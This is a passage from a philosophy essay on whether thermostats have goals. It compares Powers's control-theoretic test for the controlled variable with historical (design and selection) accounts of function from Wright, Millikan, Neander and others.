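*Control blindness*, a paper on how people misjudge one another's intentions, illustrates the theory with a person adjusting a shower. One signal in the nervous system represents the temperature of the water, and a reference signal specifies the temperature the person intends. The difference between the two signals drives the person's hand on the tap, which changes the water temperature and therefore the first signal. In an old-fashioned thermostat, the curvature of the strip corresponds to the sensed signal and the position of the fixed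 contact to the reference.

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, blamed a diagram of Wiener's for obscuring this arrangement. Psychologists took the arrow entering from the left, marked "input", for a stimulus, but it is the reference signal, which the machine's user sets. Powers thought the arrow leaving on the right, marked "output", should be labelled "irrelevant side effects". He held that a machine controls its input, and that its output varies as much as it has to. Engineers tend to say that it controls its output because they care about its effects on the world. In Cziko's example, a car's cruise control senses only speed, and burns more or less fuel to hold it against hills, headwinds or the drag of a heavy trailer, none of which it can sense. We can therefore predict when the car will arrive, but not how much fuel it will use.

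Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". On this view, a thermostat's goal is to keep whatever quantity it senses and defends at the reference value. Like Adams's appeal to the dial, this distinguishes thermostats set to 15 °C and 25 °C even during the cold spell, since their fixed contacts are in different positions. But it requires only that the strip would open the circuit at the contact's position, not that the position represents a temperature.

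### How closely a regulator holds its variable

The mathematics is simplest for a proportional regulator, which varies the heater's power continuously instead of switching it on and off. Let *p* be the temperature at the sensor, *r* the reference, and *d* the temperature the sensor would settle at with no heating. The loop gain *G* is the number of degrees of warming that the heater supplies for each degree by which *p* falls short of *r*. The heater therefore contributes *G*(*r* − *p*) degrees, and the sensed temperature is the sum of this and *d*:

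*p* = *d* + *G*(*r* − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives (1 + *G*)*p* = *Gr* + *d*, and so

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

The room from the previous section loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street, so *d* is the street temperature. Suppose the room has a proportional regulator with *G* = 99 and *r* = 20. When the street is at 10 °C, the room settles at (1,980 + 10)/100 = 19.9 °C, and the heater supplies 990 watts. If the street falls to 0 °C, the room settles at 19.8 °C, and the heater supplies 1,980 watts. A ten-degree drop in the street temperature therefore cools the room by a tenth of a degree. In general, the loop divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + *G*.

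A weaker regulator leaves a larger gap. With *G* = 4, the room settles at 18 °C when the street is at 10, and at 16 °C when the street is at 0. It reaches 20 °C only when the street is also at 20, and then it needs no heating. On this view 20 °C is still the goal, just as 65.65 miles per hour would be the goal of the cruise control that holds the car at 65. This is a little awkward, but with a high gain the gap shrinks to a tenth of a degree or so. Powers's general conclusions are about such systems, in which the sensed quantity hardly moves.

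The on-off thermostat has the same kind of loop, although it does not follow the formula exactly because its heater has only two settings. The strip stays within its band as long as the heater is powerful enough.

### The test for the controlled variable

The sensor is in plain view on a thermostat, but not in an animal, and even a visible sensor may respond to several things at once. Powers and later researchers therefore use a procedure called the test for the controlled variable:

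1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling.
2. Disturb that quantity, gently enough that the system could still correct it.
3. Compare the change with the one that an uncontrolled quantity would show. If they are about the same, abandon the guess and try another.
4. If the change is much smaller, stop the system from sensing the quantity, and check that control breaks down.

*To Mix or Not To Mix?* covers the first three steps of the test and recommends it for research on psychological therapies. *Ensoul* (2023) applies these steps to both artificial and natural systems, using a thermostat as an easy example. According to *Living Control Systems*, a review of honey-bee behaviour, a controlled variable can be identified only by disturbing it. The fourth step, which comes from Powers, excludes some things that only appear to be control systems. *When causation does not imply correlation*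 (2015) gives the example of a nail that holds an object in place against the forces on it. The object moves much less than it would without the nail, but there is no sensing to block. The paper also requires a control system to draw on a source of energy, which the nail does not do.

Powers tried the test on people. A practised subject used a control stick to move four cursors, which were short bars of light side by side on a screen. Each cursor could move only up and down. A computer also moved each cursor with its own slowly varying random disturbance, which the subject could see only through the cursor's movement. The stick moved all four cursors by equal amounts, but moved the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. Powers asked the subject to pick any one cursor and hold it as steady as possible.

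To find the chosen cursor from the data alone, Powers calculated how much each cursor would vary if the stick's movements were unrelated to its disturbance, and compared this with how much it did vary. The comparison gives a stability factor, which is zero for an uncontrolled cursor and negative for one that the subject's actions stabilise. The factor was typically between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. For the others it was between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to zero on runs of ten minutes. When Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject stopped controlling it, but covering any of the others made no difference.

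An observer who looked only for correlations would probably have picked the wrong cursor. In Powers's experiments, the stick's position usually had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the controlled quantity and more than 0.99 with the disturbance, which the subject could not see. Good control produces this pattern because the stick moves to cancel the disturbance, leaving the cursor with almost no movement to correlate with anything.

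Powers then asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant. They might keep the first and fourth cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down, or keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted at least sixteen quantities that a subject could control with the same stick, though only one at a time. Moving the stick affects all sixteen, and nothing in the apparatus favours one over the others, so if the test picks one out, the reason must lie in the subject. This is good evidence that the test can find a definite goal among many that fit a casual description of the behaviour. The evidence is stronger for people than for thermostats, though, since a person can confirm the answer.

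### A candle beside the sensor

The thermostat might be defending the temperature of the room or the temperature of its sensor. Suppose the street is at 10 °C and somebody puts a lighted candle next to the sensor, making it 5 degrees warmer than the room. (We can ignore the candle's slight effect on the room.) If the heater's power stayed the same, the sensor would rise from 19.9 to 24.9 °C and the room would stay at 19.9 °C. With the regulator working, the candle adds 5 to *d* in the formula, so the sensor settles at (1,980 + 15)/100 = 19.95 °C and the room at 14.95 °C.

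| | Before the candle | With the candle, heater unchanged | With the candle, regulator working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 19.9 °C | 24.9 °C | 19.95 °C |
| Room | 19.9 °C | 19.9 °C | 14.95 °C |

The sensor's temperature changes by a hundredth of what it would have without the regulator. The regulator changes the room's temperature by almost 5 degrees, when it need not have changed at all. The device therefore defends the temperature of its sensor, and defends the room's only when the two temperatures change together. Sealing the sensor in a box that stays at 18 °C confirms this, because the heater then runs at full power and the room warms to 30 °C.

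The test also rules out "10 °C or above" as the goal, which plasticity and persistence could not do. A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on when the strip falls to 19.5 °C, whereas a device that defended only a minimum of 10 °C would leave the heater off at that temperature.

### Quantities that the test cannot separate

The candle helps show whether the device defends the temperature of the sensor or of the room, because it warms the sensor much more than the room. An open window would cool both, so it would not distinguish between them. To separate two quantities, we need a disturbance that changes one without changing the other to match.

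The strip's temperature and its curvature are harder to distinguish. As long as nothing presses on the strip, its curvature depends on its temperature by a law of physics. Any candle, draught or heatwave that changes one also changes the other, so the test cannot show which one the device defends. We would have to bend the strip without changing its temperature, for example by pushing on it with a pencil. If the pencil bends the strip as much as two degrees of warming would, the contact opens early and the room cools. The strip then cycles between the same two curvatures as before, but at temperatures about two degrees lower. So the device defends the curvature, and it defends the temperature only because the curvature usually follows it.

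If we move a thermostat's fixed contact, the bimetallic strip settles into a new range of curvatures, while the gap between strip and contact returns to its old range. Whether moving the contact counts as a disturbance to the gap or a new reference for the curvature depends on which of the two we already took to be the controlled quantity. We can't use the test to decide, because applying it requires already knowing which changes are disturbances. Each finer intervention also picks out a variable further inside the device, and further from anything a householder would recognise as a goal.

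Other pairs of variables cannot be separated by any intervention. A device that holds a temperature at 20 °C also holds it at 68 °F, and it holds the cube of the Celsius figure at 8,000. A device that defends one quantity also defends every quantity that corresponds to it one to one. The Fahrenheit case is not a problem, since 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. The cube is slightly more of a problem because it changes the relative sizes of errors. Measured in degrees, a drop from 20 to 19 is the same size as a drop from 19 to 18, but measured in cubes it is larger. A proportional heater responds in proportion to the error in degrees, which is some reason to prefer degrees. An on-off thermostat gives no such reason, because it responds only to two thresholds, which can be marked on any scale.

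*Ensoul* points out a more practical limit. The test identifies the variable a system is controlling during a particular task, but not the full set of variables it could control or how to change the reference. This matters a good deal for animals but hardly at all for a thermostat, which has one sensor and a dial.

### Too close to the sensor

People buy thermostats to keep rooms warm, not to keep a strip of metal warm. When the candle heats the sensor and the room falls to 15 °C, most people would say that the thermostat has failed, even after learning that its sensor was at 19.95 °C. The worker in the nitroglycerin factory who held the thermometer under the cold tap also controlled the sensed quantity perfectly, but did nothing to cool the nitroglycerin.

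Powers answers that this confuses the user's goal with the device's. A control system is useful to us only if its input depends strictly on the thing we want controlled, so engineers have to shield the input from every other influence, for example by hanging a thermostat on an inside wall, away from the fire. The candle defeats this shielding, but the loop still works as before. Someone who believes that designers determine a device's goal will reply that the goal was always a warm room and that the candle made the device miss it.

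Powers's answer seems right for the device alone. Nothing inside the thermostat distinguishes a warm room from a cold room with a candle by the sensor, so nothing inside it could make one its goal rather than the other. The answer is less convincing for people. Someone who wants a warm room does not just want a thermometer to read 20 °C, and would be annoyed to discover the candle. A defender of the theory can reply that people have many senses and many control loops, which form a hierarchy in Powers's theory, so a person who shivers or notices the flame has other perceptions to correct. The thermostat's goal does not depend on whether every human goal comes down to a perception, which is a much larger question.

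### Whether there is a loop at all

The control-theoretic view assumes that a feedback loop is a real feature of a device rather than something we read into it. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics of *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* had attacked its behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", but both sides accepted the concept of feedback "on more or less intuitive grounds". The concept needs some care because a system may appear to have a feedback loop under one choice of variables but not under another.

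The steady-state formula already illustrates this. If we substitute it into the expression for the heater's contribution, *G*(*r* − *p*), we get *G*(*r* − *d*)/(1 + *G*), or 0.99(20 − *d*) with the figures used above, which no longer includes the sensed temperature, *p*. The heater can therefore look as if it simply responds to the weather, like one built with an outdoor thermometer and no feedback. Powers called this kind of mistake the "behavioural illusion". For example, a bird with eyes fixed in its head follows a bug by turning to keep the bug's image still on its retina. The geometry makes the turn match the bug's movement so exactly that it can be mistaken for a calibrated response.

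The choice of variables here only hides the feedback loop, which a new disturbance will reveal. Suppose five guests enter the room, each giving off about 100 watts. The heater with the street thermometer doesn't respond to them, and the room warms by 5 degrees to 24.9 °C. The thermostat reduces the heating, and the room warms only to 19.95 °C. The two devices differ in how they are built and in what they would do, whichever variables we use to describe them.

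Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, builds two causal models of Watt's governor for different timescales. The first describes its moment-to-moment behaviour as a loop, in which the engine's speed affects the angle of the arms, the arms affect the steam, and the steam affects how the speed changes. The second describes the engine after it has settled and has no loop. The workload determines the supply of steam, which determines the speed and the angle of the arms. Weinberger regards both models as correct for their own timescales, and argues that people have neglected the governor's achievement in matching the supply of steam to the work. Powers could accept this and still say that the governor controls speed, since it senses speed. Disconnecting the spindle from the engine, so that the governor no longer senses speed, also stops it from matching steam to work.

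Weinberger also finds negative feedback loops in systems that nobody would expect to have goals. In a bath with the tap running and the plug out, deeper water increases the pressure at the drain, which speeds up the outflow and makes the water shallower. If we widen the drain, the outflow rises for a while and then falls back until it equals the inflow again. The outflow therefore resists the disturbance, and would pass the test as far as the third step. In Weinberger's analysis, even a swinging pendulum has a negative feedback loop that keeps it stable. This complicates the reply to Bedau that pendulums lack negative feedback, because both pendulums and baths have it in the mathematical sense, in which a variable reduces its own rate of change. The stricter requirement of a sensor and a separate energy supply still seems reasonable, though a defender of the bath could call the pressure at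 the drain a sensor.

It is difficult to say whether the knee jerk has a goal, because the answer depends on which variable we study. As Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel held that this reflex is not goal-directed because it lacks persistence. *Living Control Systems*, following the psychologist Richard Marken, treats it as control. The doctor's hammer stretches a muscle in the thigh, the muscle contracts to undo the stretch, and the leg kicks as a side effect. We find a mere reflex if we study the position of the foot, but a regulator if we study the length of the muscle. In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel wondered whether the same system might often be classified either way, depending on the analyst's perspective and assumptions.

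Whether feedback is "stabilising" similarly depends on what it is measured against. Barker (2019), in *Species and Other Evolving Lineages as Feedback Systems*, imagines two populations of a Brazilian plant in which the spread of a new green form and the flow of genes between the populations reinforce each other. This feedback is destabilising relative to the plants' original red and purple, but it helps to hold the two populations together.

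The examples undermine the idea that a device has exactly one loop, which any competent observer would find. A system may defend several quantities on several timescales, and the view then assigns it several goals. The observer is still not free to decide what a system controls. Someone who tests the position of the foot and finds no control has guessed the wrong variable, and can try another.

### The dial and the sensor

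Turning the dial from 20 to 22 °C makes the room about two degrees warmer, and so does a faulty sensor that reads two degrees low. The regulator responds only to the difference between the reference and the reading, so raising the reference by two degrees has the same effect on the heater as lowering the reading by two. With the street at 10 °C and *G* = 99, the room settles at 21.88 °C in both cases. Doubling the heater's power with the dial at 20 °C moves the room only from 19.9 to 19.95 °C. The room's final temperature therefore depends about equally on the dial and the sensor, and it is not obvious why the goal should be in the dial.

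A defender of the view can point out that the reading settles at 21.88 after somebody turns the dial but at 19.88 with the faulty sensor, and conclude that in the second case the device is pursuing its old goal on bad information. This difference is real, but it concerns a signal inside the device. Relying on it means taking the goal to be a value of the reading rather than a temperature of the room or even of the strip.

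A manufacturer could design a thermostat's dial to move the fixed contact or to turn the mount that holds the bimetallic strip. Strictly, the first design changes the reference and the second changes the sensor, but no householder would notice the difference. It would be odd if the thermostat's goal depended on which design the manufacturer chose. It seems more sensible to say that the reference and the sensor's calibration jointly fix a temperature, and that neither contains the goal by itself.

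Watt's governor is a harder case for this view, because its reference has no definite value. In the equation that Weinberger discusses, the torque from the steam is *k*(*ω*ᵣ − *ω*) + *b*, where *ω* is the engine's speed, *ω*ᵣ the "desired" speed, and *b* a constant called the bias. Suppose *k* is 10. Then a desired speed of 100 with a bias of 50 gives 1,050 − 10*ω*, and so does a desired speed of 105 with no bias, so both describe the same governor. Weinberger concludes that nothing inside it corresponds to a desired speed. We can identify the speed at which the steam shuts off completely, as we identify the temperature at which a heater stops, but mill owners did not want their engines to run at that speed. The test still shows that the governor defends speed, but not which speed is the goal.

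A regulator that adds up its past errors can eliminate the bias, the gap between the value it corrects towards and the value it holds. An integral controller, the kind that Weinberger finds in modern cruise control, keeps adjusting its output as long as any error remains, so it can settle only when the reading equals the reference exactly. But the value it holds is the sensor's reading, which can differ from the room temperature. If a candle made the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the air, an integral thermostat set to 20 °C would hold the sensor at exactly 20 °C and the room at 15 °C.

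## The view that design or selection fixes the goal

On the historical view, a thermostat's goal depends on why the device exists and works as it does, so someone who examined only the device might not discover it. Suppose a thermostat holds its sensor at exactly 20 °C beside a candle while the room is at 15 °C. On this view it has missed its goal, because people make and buy thermostats to keep rooms warm, although the control-theoretic view says it has reached it. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the historical view its best-known form in the 1970s. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others applied it to living things, with natural selection in place of the manufacturer.

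### Wright's formula

Wright proposed that a system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

A rabbit runs from a dog because running tends to take it away from the dog. Wright called this kind of explanation a "consequence-etiology", meaning that it explains how a behaviour came about partly by the behaviour's own consequences. Running had this tendency before the dog appeared, so the explanation doesn't require the future to affect the past.

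When its strip is cold, a thermostat switches on the heater. This tends to warm the room, raise the heating bill and wear out the contact, so all three effects meet the first condition. The second condition excludes the bill and the wear. The immediate cause of the heater coming on is that the strip has straightened and closed the contact. But the manufacturer could just as easily have mounted the strip so that cold opened the contact, and chose not to because a heater that comes on in the cold keeps a room warm. The householder bought the device for the same reason, and nobody chose it because it raises the bill. The dial setting makes the goal 20 °C in particular, since somebody positioned the fixed contact to keep the room at that temperature. Someone who wanted only "10 °C or above" would have set the dial to 10.

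The word "because" in the formula is ambiguous. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, contrasts two interpretations of Wright. On the first, a goal is an effect with the right kind of causal history, while on the second, the goal itself explains the behaviour in a way that we cannot restate in terms of ordinary causes. Wright's writings give some support to both. Wright thought, for example, that we can often see that a cat is stalking or a squirrel is building a nest without knowing the animal's ancestry. If we approached a thermostat in the same way, we would again be judging its goal by how flexibly it behaves. The historical view needs the first interpretation, on which "because" refers to how the behaviour came about.

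### Functions without goals

Wright also proposed that the function of *X* is *Z* if *X* is there because it does *Z* and *Z* is a consequence of *X*'s being there. Tugby points out that this covers chairs as well as organs, since people keep making a type of chair because it is comfortable to sit on. But a function is not the same as a goal. In Tugby's examples, coat pegs and fridge magnets have functions but are too simple to have goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, similarly notes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

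Wright's formula for goals excludes coat pegs, because they don't do anything, but it includes a plain electric heater with no thermostat. The heater's glowing tends to warm the room, and it glows because somebody designed it to glow for that reason. Yet few people would say that a heater left on in July is aiming at a warm room. The historical view is more plausible if it adds its rivals' condition that a system with a goal must work by feedback. A thermostat can then have a goal because it meets that condition, and its history determines which goal it has.

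Wright's own example of plankton makes even this division of labour uncertain. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can establish with lamps, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal. If we treat the thermostat the same way, its goal is to keep its strip at a certain temperature, as Powers thought, and a warm room is only its function. A defender of the historical view can reply that Wright misapplied the formula. The plankton's ancestors passed on this way of swimming because it kept them safe, so safety meets both conditions.

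### Malfunction as a test

It must be possible for a system to fail to reach its goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat this as a requirement on any explanation that appeals to goals, and theories based on flexible behaviour have trouble meeting it. The historical view meets it easily in the candle case. Switching the heater off when the strip is warm usually keeps a room from overheating, and the manufacturer designed the device to do this for that reason. The candle makes the method fail on one occasion, but it doesn't change the manufacturer's reason for choosing it.

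A thermostat whose contact has welded shut is a harder case. The heater never stops, the room reaches 30 °C, and the device no longer tends to hold the room at 20 °C, so it fails Wright's first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* raises the same difficulty for the function formula. Later theorists dropped the condition and appealed to the history of the type instead. Someone's pineal gland can have the function of secreting melatonin even if it cannot secrete any, because glands of that type helped earlier people by secreting it. The welded thermostat likewise keeps the goal for which people made and bought others of its kind.

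Tugby illustrates malfunction with a diseased heart and a wooden spoon. Neither can pump blood, but only the heart is defective. Similarly, a thermostat with a welded contact and an ordinary switch left on have the same effect on a heater, but only the thermostat is broken. A theory based only on what the two devices do now, or would do in other conditions, has no obvious way to explain the difference.

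The philosopher Christopher Boorse explains malfunction by statistics instead. On his account, a heart that does not beat is defective because hearts typically beat and so contribute to survival. Critics have imagined a pandemic that stops most hearts, after which failing to beat would be typical. Boorse replies that we should consider a longer period, in which most hearts did beat. That reply would not help with a new model of thermostat if all 10,000 units left the factory with their contacts welded shut. All the units would be broken even though none had ever regulated anything, and the designer's intention would explain why.

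The designer's intention also helps with an objection in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), that the formula cannot account for behaviour directed at impossible goals. An inventor might build a wheel that is supposed to turn for ever without power. Turning the wheel does not tend to produce perpetual motion, and no earlier wheel produced it. The inventor's plan still explains why the wheel exists, but this explanation departs from the formula because it relies on a false belief about the wheel's effects rather than on any effect the wheel tends to have.

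The historical view explains well what a broken thermostat is *supposed* to do, but it may not explain what the thermostat is *trying* to do. Most people would agree that the welded thermostat is supposed to keep the room at 20 °C, but it would be strange to say that it is still trying to. A defender of control theory can say that the device lost its goal when the contact welded, and that "broken" describes its relation to us.

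### Natural selection in place of the maker

Natural selection has no plans, so it can give a part of an organism a function only if parts of that type succeeded in the past. Neander (1991) defined a part's function as what parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so caused selection to favour the genes responsible for the part. Millikan (1993), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, likewise takes functions to depend on evolutionary history rather than on current dispositions. On most versions of the theory, the relevant history is recent. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they are no longer for flying. Similarly, if a householder installs a new heating system and leaves the old thermostat on the wall because it looks nice, the thermostat is no longer for heating on a recent-history theory.

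Requiring selection also avoids some counterexamples to Wright's formula for functions. Nahas mentions a leaking gas hose that knocks out anyone who tries to mend it. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and this is a consequence of its being there, so under the formula knocking people out is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar case of a man who cannot let go of an electrified pole because of the current. Wright later required the consequence to be a "virtue", which in biology means an adaptive one. Other theorists require a process of selection, which excludes the gas hose because it was not selected from among hoses that leaked in other ways.

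### The frog and the fly

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past it. Usually it catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. We can say that selection favoured this behaviour because it caught flies, because it caught food, or because it aimed the tongue at small, dark, moving things, which in the frogs' surroundings were mostly flies. All three explanations seem to be true. Snapping at the pellet was a mistake if the frog was after food, but not if it was after small, dark, moving things.

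Philosophers usually discuss this as a problem about what a state of the frog's brain represents, but it also affects goals. On David Papineau's version of the theory, a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour the ability to form that desire. If selection favoured sexual desire because it led to babies, it is unclear whether people desire sex or babies.

We can exclude some candidate goals by asking what selection would have favoured in other circumstances. The frogs' snapping would not have spread if flies had contained no nourishment, but it would have spread just as well if the small, dark, moving things had been nourishing beetles. So the prey had to be nourishing but did not have to be flies. This does not exclude the goal of snapping at small, dark, moving things, because snapping at them was how the frogs got their food.

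The thermostat's history has the same structure. Manufacturers kept making thermostats because the devices switched on heaters when their strips were cold, because they warmed rooms, and because they kept customers comfortable. Okasha argues that if a behaviour brings about an outcome that leads to some benefit, the outcome is as good a candidate for the function as the benefit is. Which one we call "the" function is then partly a matter of convention, and Okasha suspects the same is true of "the" goal.

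*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* defines the difficulty more exactly. A theory has a problem of indeterminacy if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. By this standard, a historical theory that gives the thermostat several goals has this problem only if science and common sense assign the thermostat a single goal.

### Ways of choosing among the candidates

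Millikan argues that the frog's brain state represents food. She focuses on the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey, and asks what had to be true when that system fed the frog's ancestors. There had to be food where the tongue went, since an image on the retina could not have fed them. Applied to a thermostat, the same reasoning favours the view that its goal concerns the temperature of the room rather than that of the strip. People kept buying thermostats because their rooms were warm, and a warm strip in a cold room would have been useless to them. On this view, a thermostat warmed by a candle is in error about the room, just as a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error about food.

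But benefits seem to make the goal too specific. An infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, nor would a healthy fly with a crow next to it, so perhaps the frog's goal is uninfected food with no crow nearby. Similarly, heating an empty house benefits nobody, so a thermostat that did so all weekend would be missing its goal. Another difficulty is that the benefits also depend on earlier steps in the causal chain. Frogs could catch flies only because light from the flies reached their eyes, and thermostats could keep rooms from overheating only because their strips got warm too. Millikan excludes conditions such as oxygen and gravity because they do not vary with the frog's brain state, but this does not exclude the strip's temperature, which varies with the position of the contact.

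Paul Pietroski uses the story of the kimu to argue that the benefit can be the wrong answer. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them detect red and enjoy it. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red of the sunrise or of some flowers, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state that red causes therefore represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing a sunrise. This defence might work for animals whose behaviour we are trying to make sense of as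 reasonable, but a thermostat, which responds to a candle much as a kimu responds to the flag, has no reasons of either kind.

Neander thinks that appealing to benefits also gives the wrong result for the frog. Scientific theories of vision explain how an animal detects visible features before it registers invisible ones such as nourishment. On this approach, the frog's brain state represents something small, dark and moving. The corresponding answer for a thermostat is the temperature of its strip, so the historical view would agree with the control-theoretic one. This answer is attractive partly because it separates malfunction from bad luck. A frog that snaps at a pellet is healthy, and a repairer would find nothing to fix in the thermostat beside the candle. The drawback is that the candle no longer causes a failure, though explaining that failure was one of the main reasons for adopting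 the historical view.

A third proposal comes from Fred Dretske, who discussed sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which in their home waters means down into mud where there is little oxygen. Oxygen kills these bacteria, so someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. We can say that the magnets indicated wrongly where the mud was, but we can equally say that they are there to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field and did so correctly. Giving the bacteria a second way of detecting the mud, such as by light, would not settle which description is right, because they might then be detecting "magnetic north or dim light".

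In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents a thing, rather than the signals from it, only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting that thing. Such a creature has no fixed list of signals that it could be detecting instead. On this suggestion, a thermostat with one sensor has no determinate goal concerning the room, and adding a second sensor would not give it one. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of signals that any creature learns to use is finite. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement for content. That requirement excluded perceptual systems that work from birth, which also seem able to make mistakes.

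Some philosophers accept that a selected state has no single precise content. This may be the most reasonable response for a frog or a thermostat. Selection rules out many candidates, such as the heating bill, but leaves more than one. But anyone who accepts this about the thermostat also accepts the premise that nothing settles which goal it has. To maintain that thermostats have goals, they would have to argue that something can have a goal without having any one goal in particular.

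An artefact's goal can be more definite than a frog's, because a designer can intend one thing and not another that always goes with it. If a written specification called for a room between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, it would settle whether the intended goal was that band or exactly 20 °C, which no experiment on the device could do. The historical view can therefore distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour better than its rivals can. But the thermostat's goal is then only as definite as the designer's intention. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan held that no existing naturalistic theory, including the teleological ones, picks out the fine-grained contents that we assume mental representations have. One can still think that designers have precise intentions, even though selection alone has not yet explained them.

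### A thermostat that nobody made

Suppose a storm in a scrapyard throws together a bimetallic strip, a contact and a heater, and the result keeps a shed at 20 °C. The device is physically identical to a factory-made thermostat, but neither design nor selection produced it, so on the historical view it has no goal. That conclusion seems wrong if a device's goal depends only on how it works, because the two devices work in the same way.

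*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a more dramatic case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a human being. The copy has no evolutionary history, so theories like those of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander imply that its thoughts are not about anything. Many people find this unbelievable, since the copy talks and acts as we do. It is easier to believe that the accidental thermostat has no goal. If its contact rusted shut, it would be odd to call the thermostat broken, because it was never supposed to do anything.

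Defenders of the historical view can also reply that first impressions are a poor guide to what goals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these theories are usually about the real nature of mental states, as chemistry is about the real nature of water. People can recognise water without knowing what it is. Likewise, we may recognise a goal by behaviour even if history makes it a goal. Okasha draws a similar distinction in criticising Nagel, who objected to a rival theory partly because observers cannot see the inner programs it appeals to.

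An accidental thermostat can also acquire a history. If the farmer who owns the shed finds it and keeps it because it stops the paint from freezing, it is now there because of what it does. Tugby gives a similar example from nature, originally Boorse's, of sea turtles that dig holes for their eggs with their flippers. Digging seems to be one of the flippers' functions whether or not selection originally favoured them for it. A selectionist can answer that turtles that dug badly left fewer young, so selection has since maintained flippers partly for digging. Oddly, this implies that the first turtle to dig a successful nest used its flippers for something that was not yet their function. A found object, though, can gain a function immediately. A stone becomes a hammer when somebody picks it up to drive in a stake, and stops being one when they throw it away.

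### Makers, installers and users

Most thermostats are made, installed and used by different people, who may want different things. A manufacturer wants to sell thermostats. A landlord installs one in a flat to keep the pipes from freezing and the bills low, and locks the dial at 18 °C. The tenant wants a comfortable evening, and tapes an ice pack next to the sensor. If the ice pack keeps the sensor 4 degrees colder than the air, the flat warms to about 22 °C.

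On Wright's formula, it's not clear what goal this thermostat now has. The landlord put it on the wall because it tends to keep the flat at 18 °C, and the tenant arranged for the heater to run at 21 °C because this tends to make the flat comfortable. Giving priority to the designer would mean that the stone did not become a hammer, and that a device invented for one purpose could never acquire another. Giving priority to the most recent user would mean that a visitor who hung a coat on the thermostat changed its goal. It seems better to say that the device has one goal as part of the landlord's plans and another as part of the tenant's. Both are fairly definite, but nothing makes either of them *the* goal of the thermostat.

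Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which pursues victims its designers never meant it to harm, raises a related problem. If the fault is in a single weapon, it is a malfunction like the welded contact. But every weapon of that design might home in on ambulances because their engines are as hot as tanks'. On the historical view, all these weapons have the goal of hitting tanks and are very bad at it. Knowing that goal is little help in predicting what the weapons will do, because for that we have to know what they track. The designers' intention matters when we ask whether the weapons are working as they should. And if an army learned what the weapons did and went on ordering them for that reason, their goal would change on the historical view too, even though the weapons were physically the same.

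### Given goals and a device's own goals

Tugby raises the more basic objection that if a thermostat has a goal because of what its designer intended, we have explained one purposive notion by another, since an intention already has a goal. This makes no progress towards explaining all purposes in terms of ordinary causes.

A defender can reply that the thermostat's goal and the designer's goal need different explanations. The way people use a word explains its meaning, even though it does not explain how people come to mean anything. The designer's intentions could likewise explain the thermostat's goal, and selection might explain those intentions, as Papineau's theory of desires attempts to do. However, none of our ancestors wanted a room thermostat, so selection cannot have favoured that desire directly. The theory has to explain new desires as built from older ones or from simpler concepts,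 and uncertainty about what selection favoured in the simpler cases may carry over to the new ones. Nahas instead concludes that the purposes of artefacts presuppose agents and so can't be used to explain what agency is.

The goal that somebody gave a device may differ from the goal that the device itself has. Nahas calls the purpose of a knife extrinsic, because it comes from the knife's maker or user, and the purposiveness of an organism intrinsic, because it comes from the organism's own activity. The manufacturer and the householder gave the thermostat the goal of a warm room. The accidental thermostat was given no goal, and the landlord and the tenant gave their thermostat different ones. These people's intentions do not conflict with the results of Powers's test if the test reveals what the device itself is directed at. A designer's intentions may cause a device to have its own goal,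 by determining its mechanism, without constituting that goal. A designer who meant to build a thermostat for 20 °C but put the contact in the wrong place may have built one whose own goal is 25 °C.

Having a purpose that somebody gave it doesn't show that a device is an agent, since even a coat peg has one. A goal-based account of agency that counts thermostats as agents but not coat pegs therefore needs some further difference between them, and feedback is the obvious candidate. But if feedback makes the difference, the maker's intention explains only which of the thermostat's effects people wanted, not why it has a goal at all.

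## The view that simple regulators have no goals of their own

Some philosophers think that a thermostat's goal belongs to the people who make and use it, and that the device itself aims at nothing. They disagree about what it lacks. Some say needs, while others say beliefs and desires, the ability to learn, or a body that has to keep itself in existence. They also disagree about whether bacteria have goals of their own.

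### Carrying out a purpose

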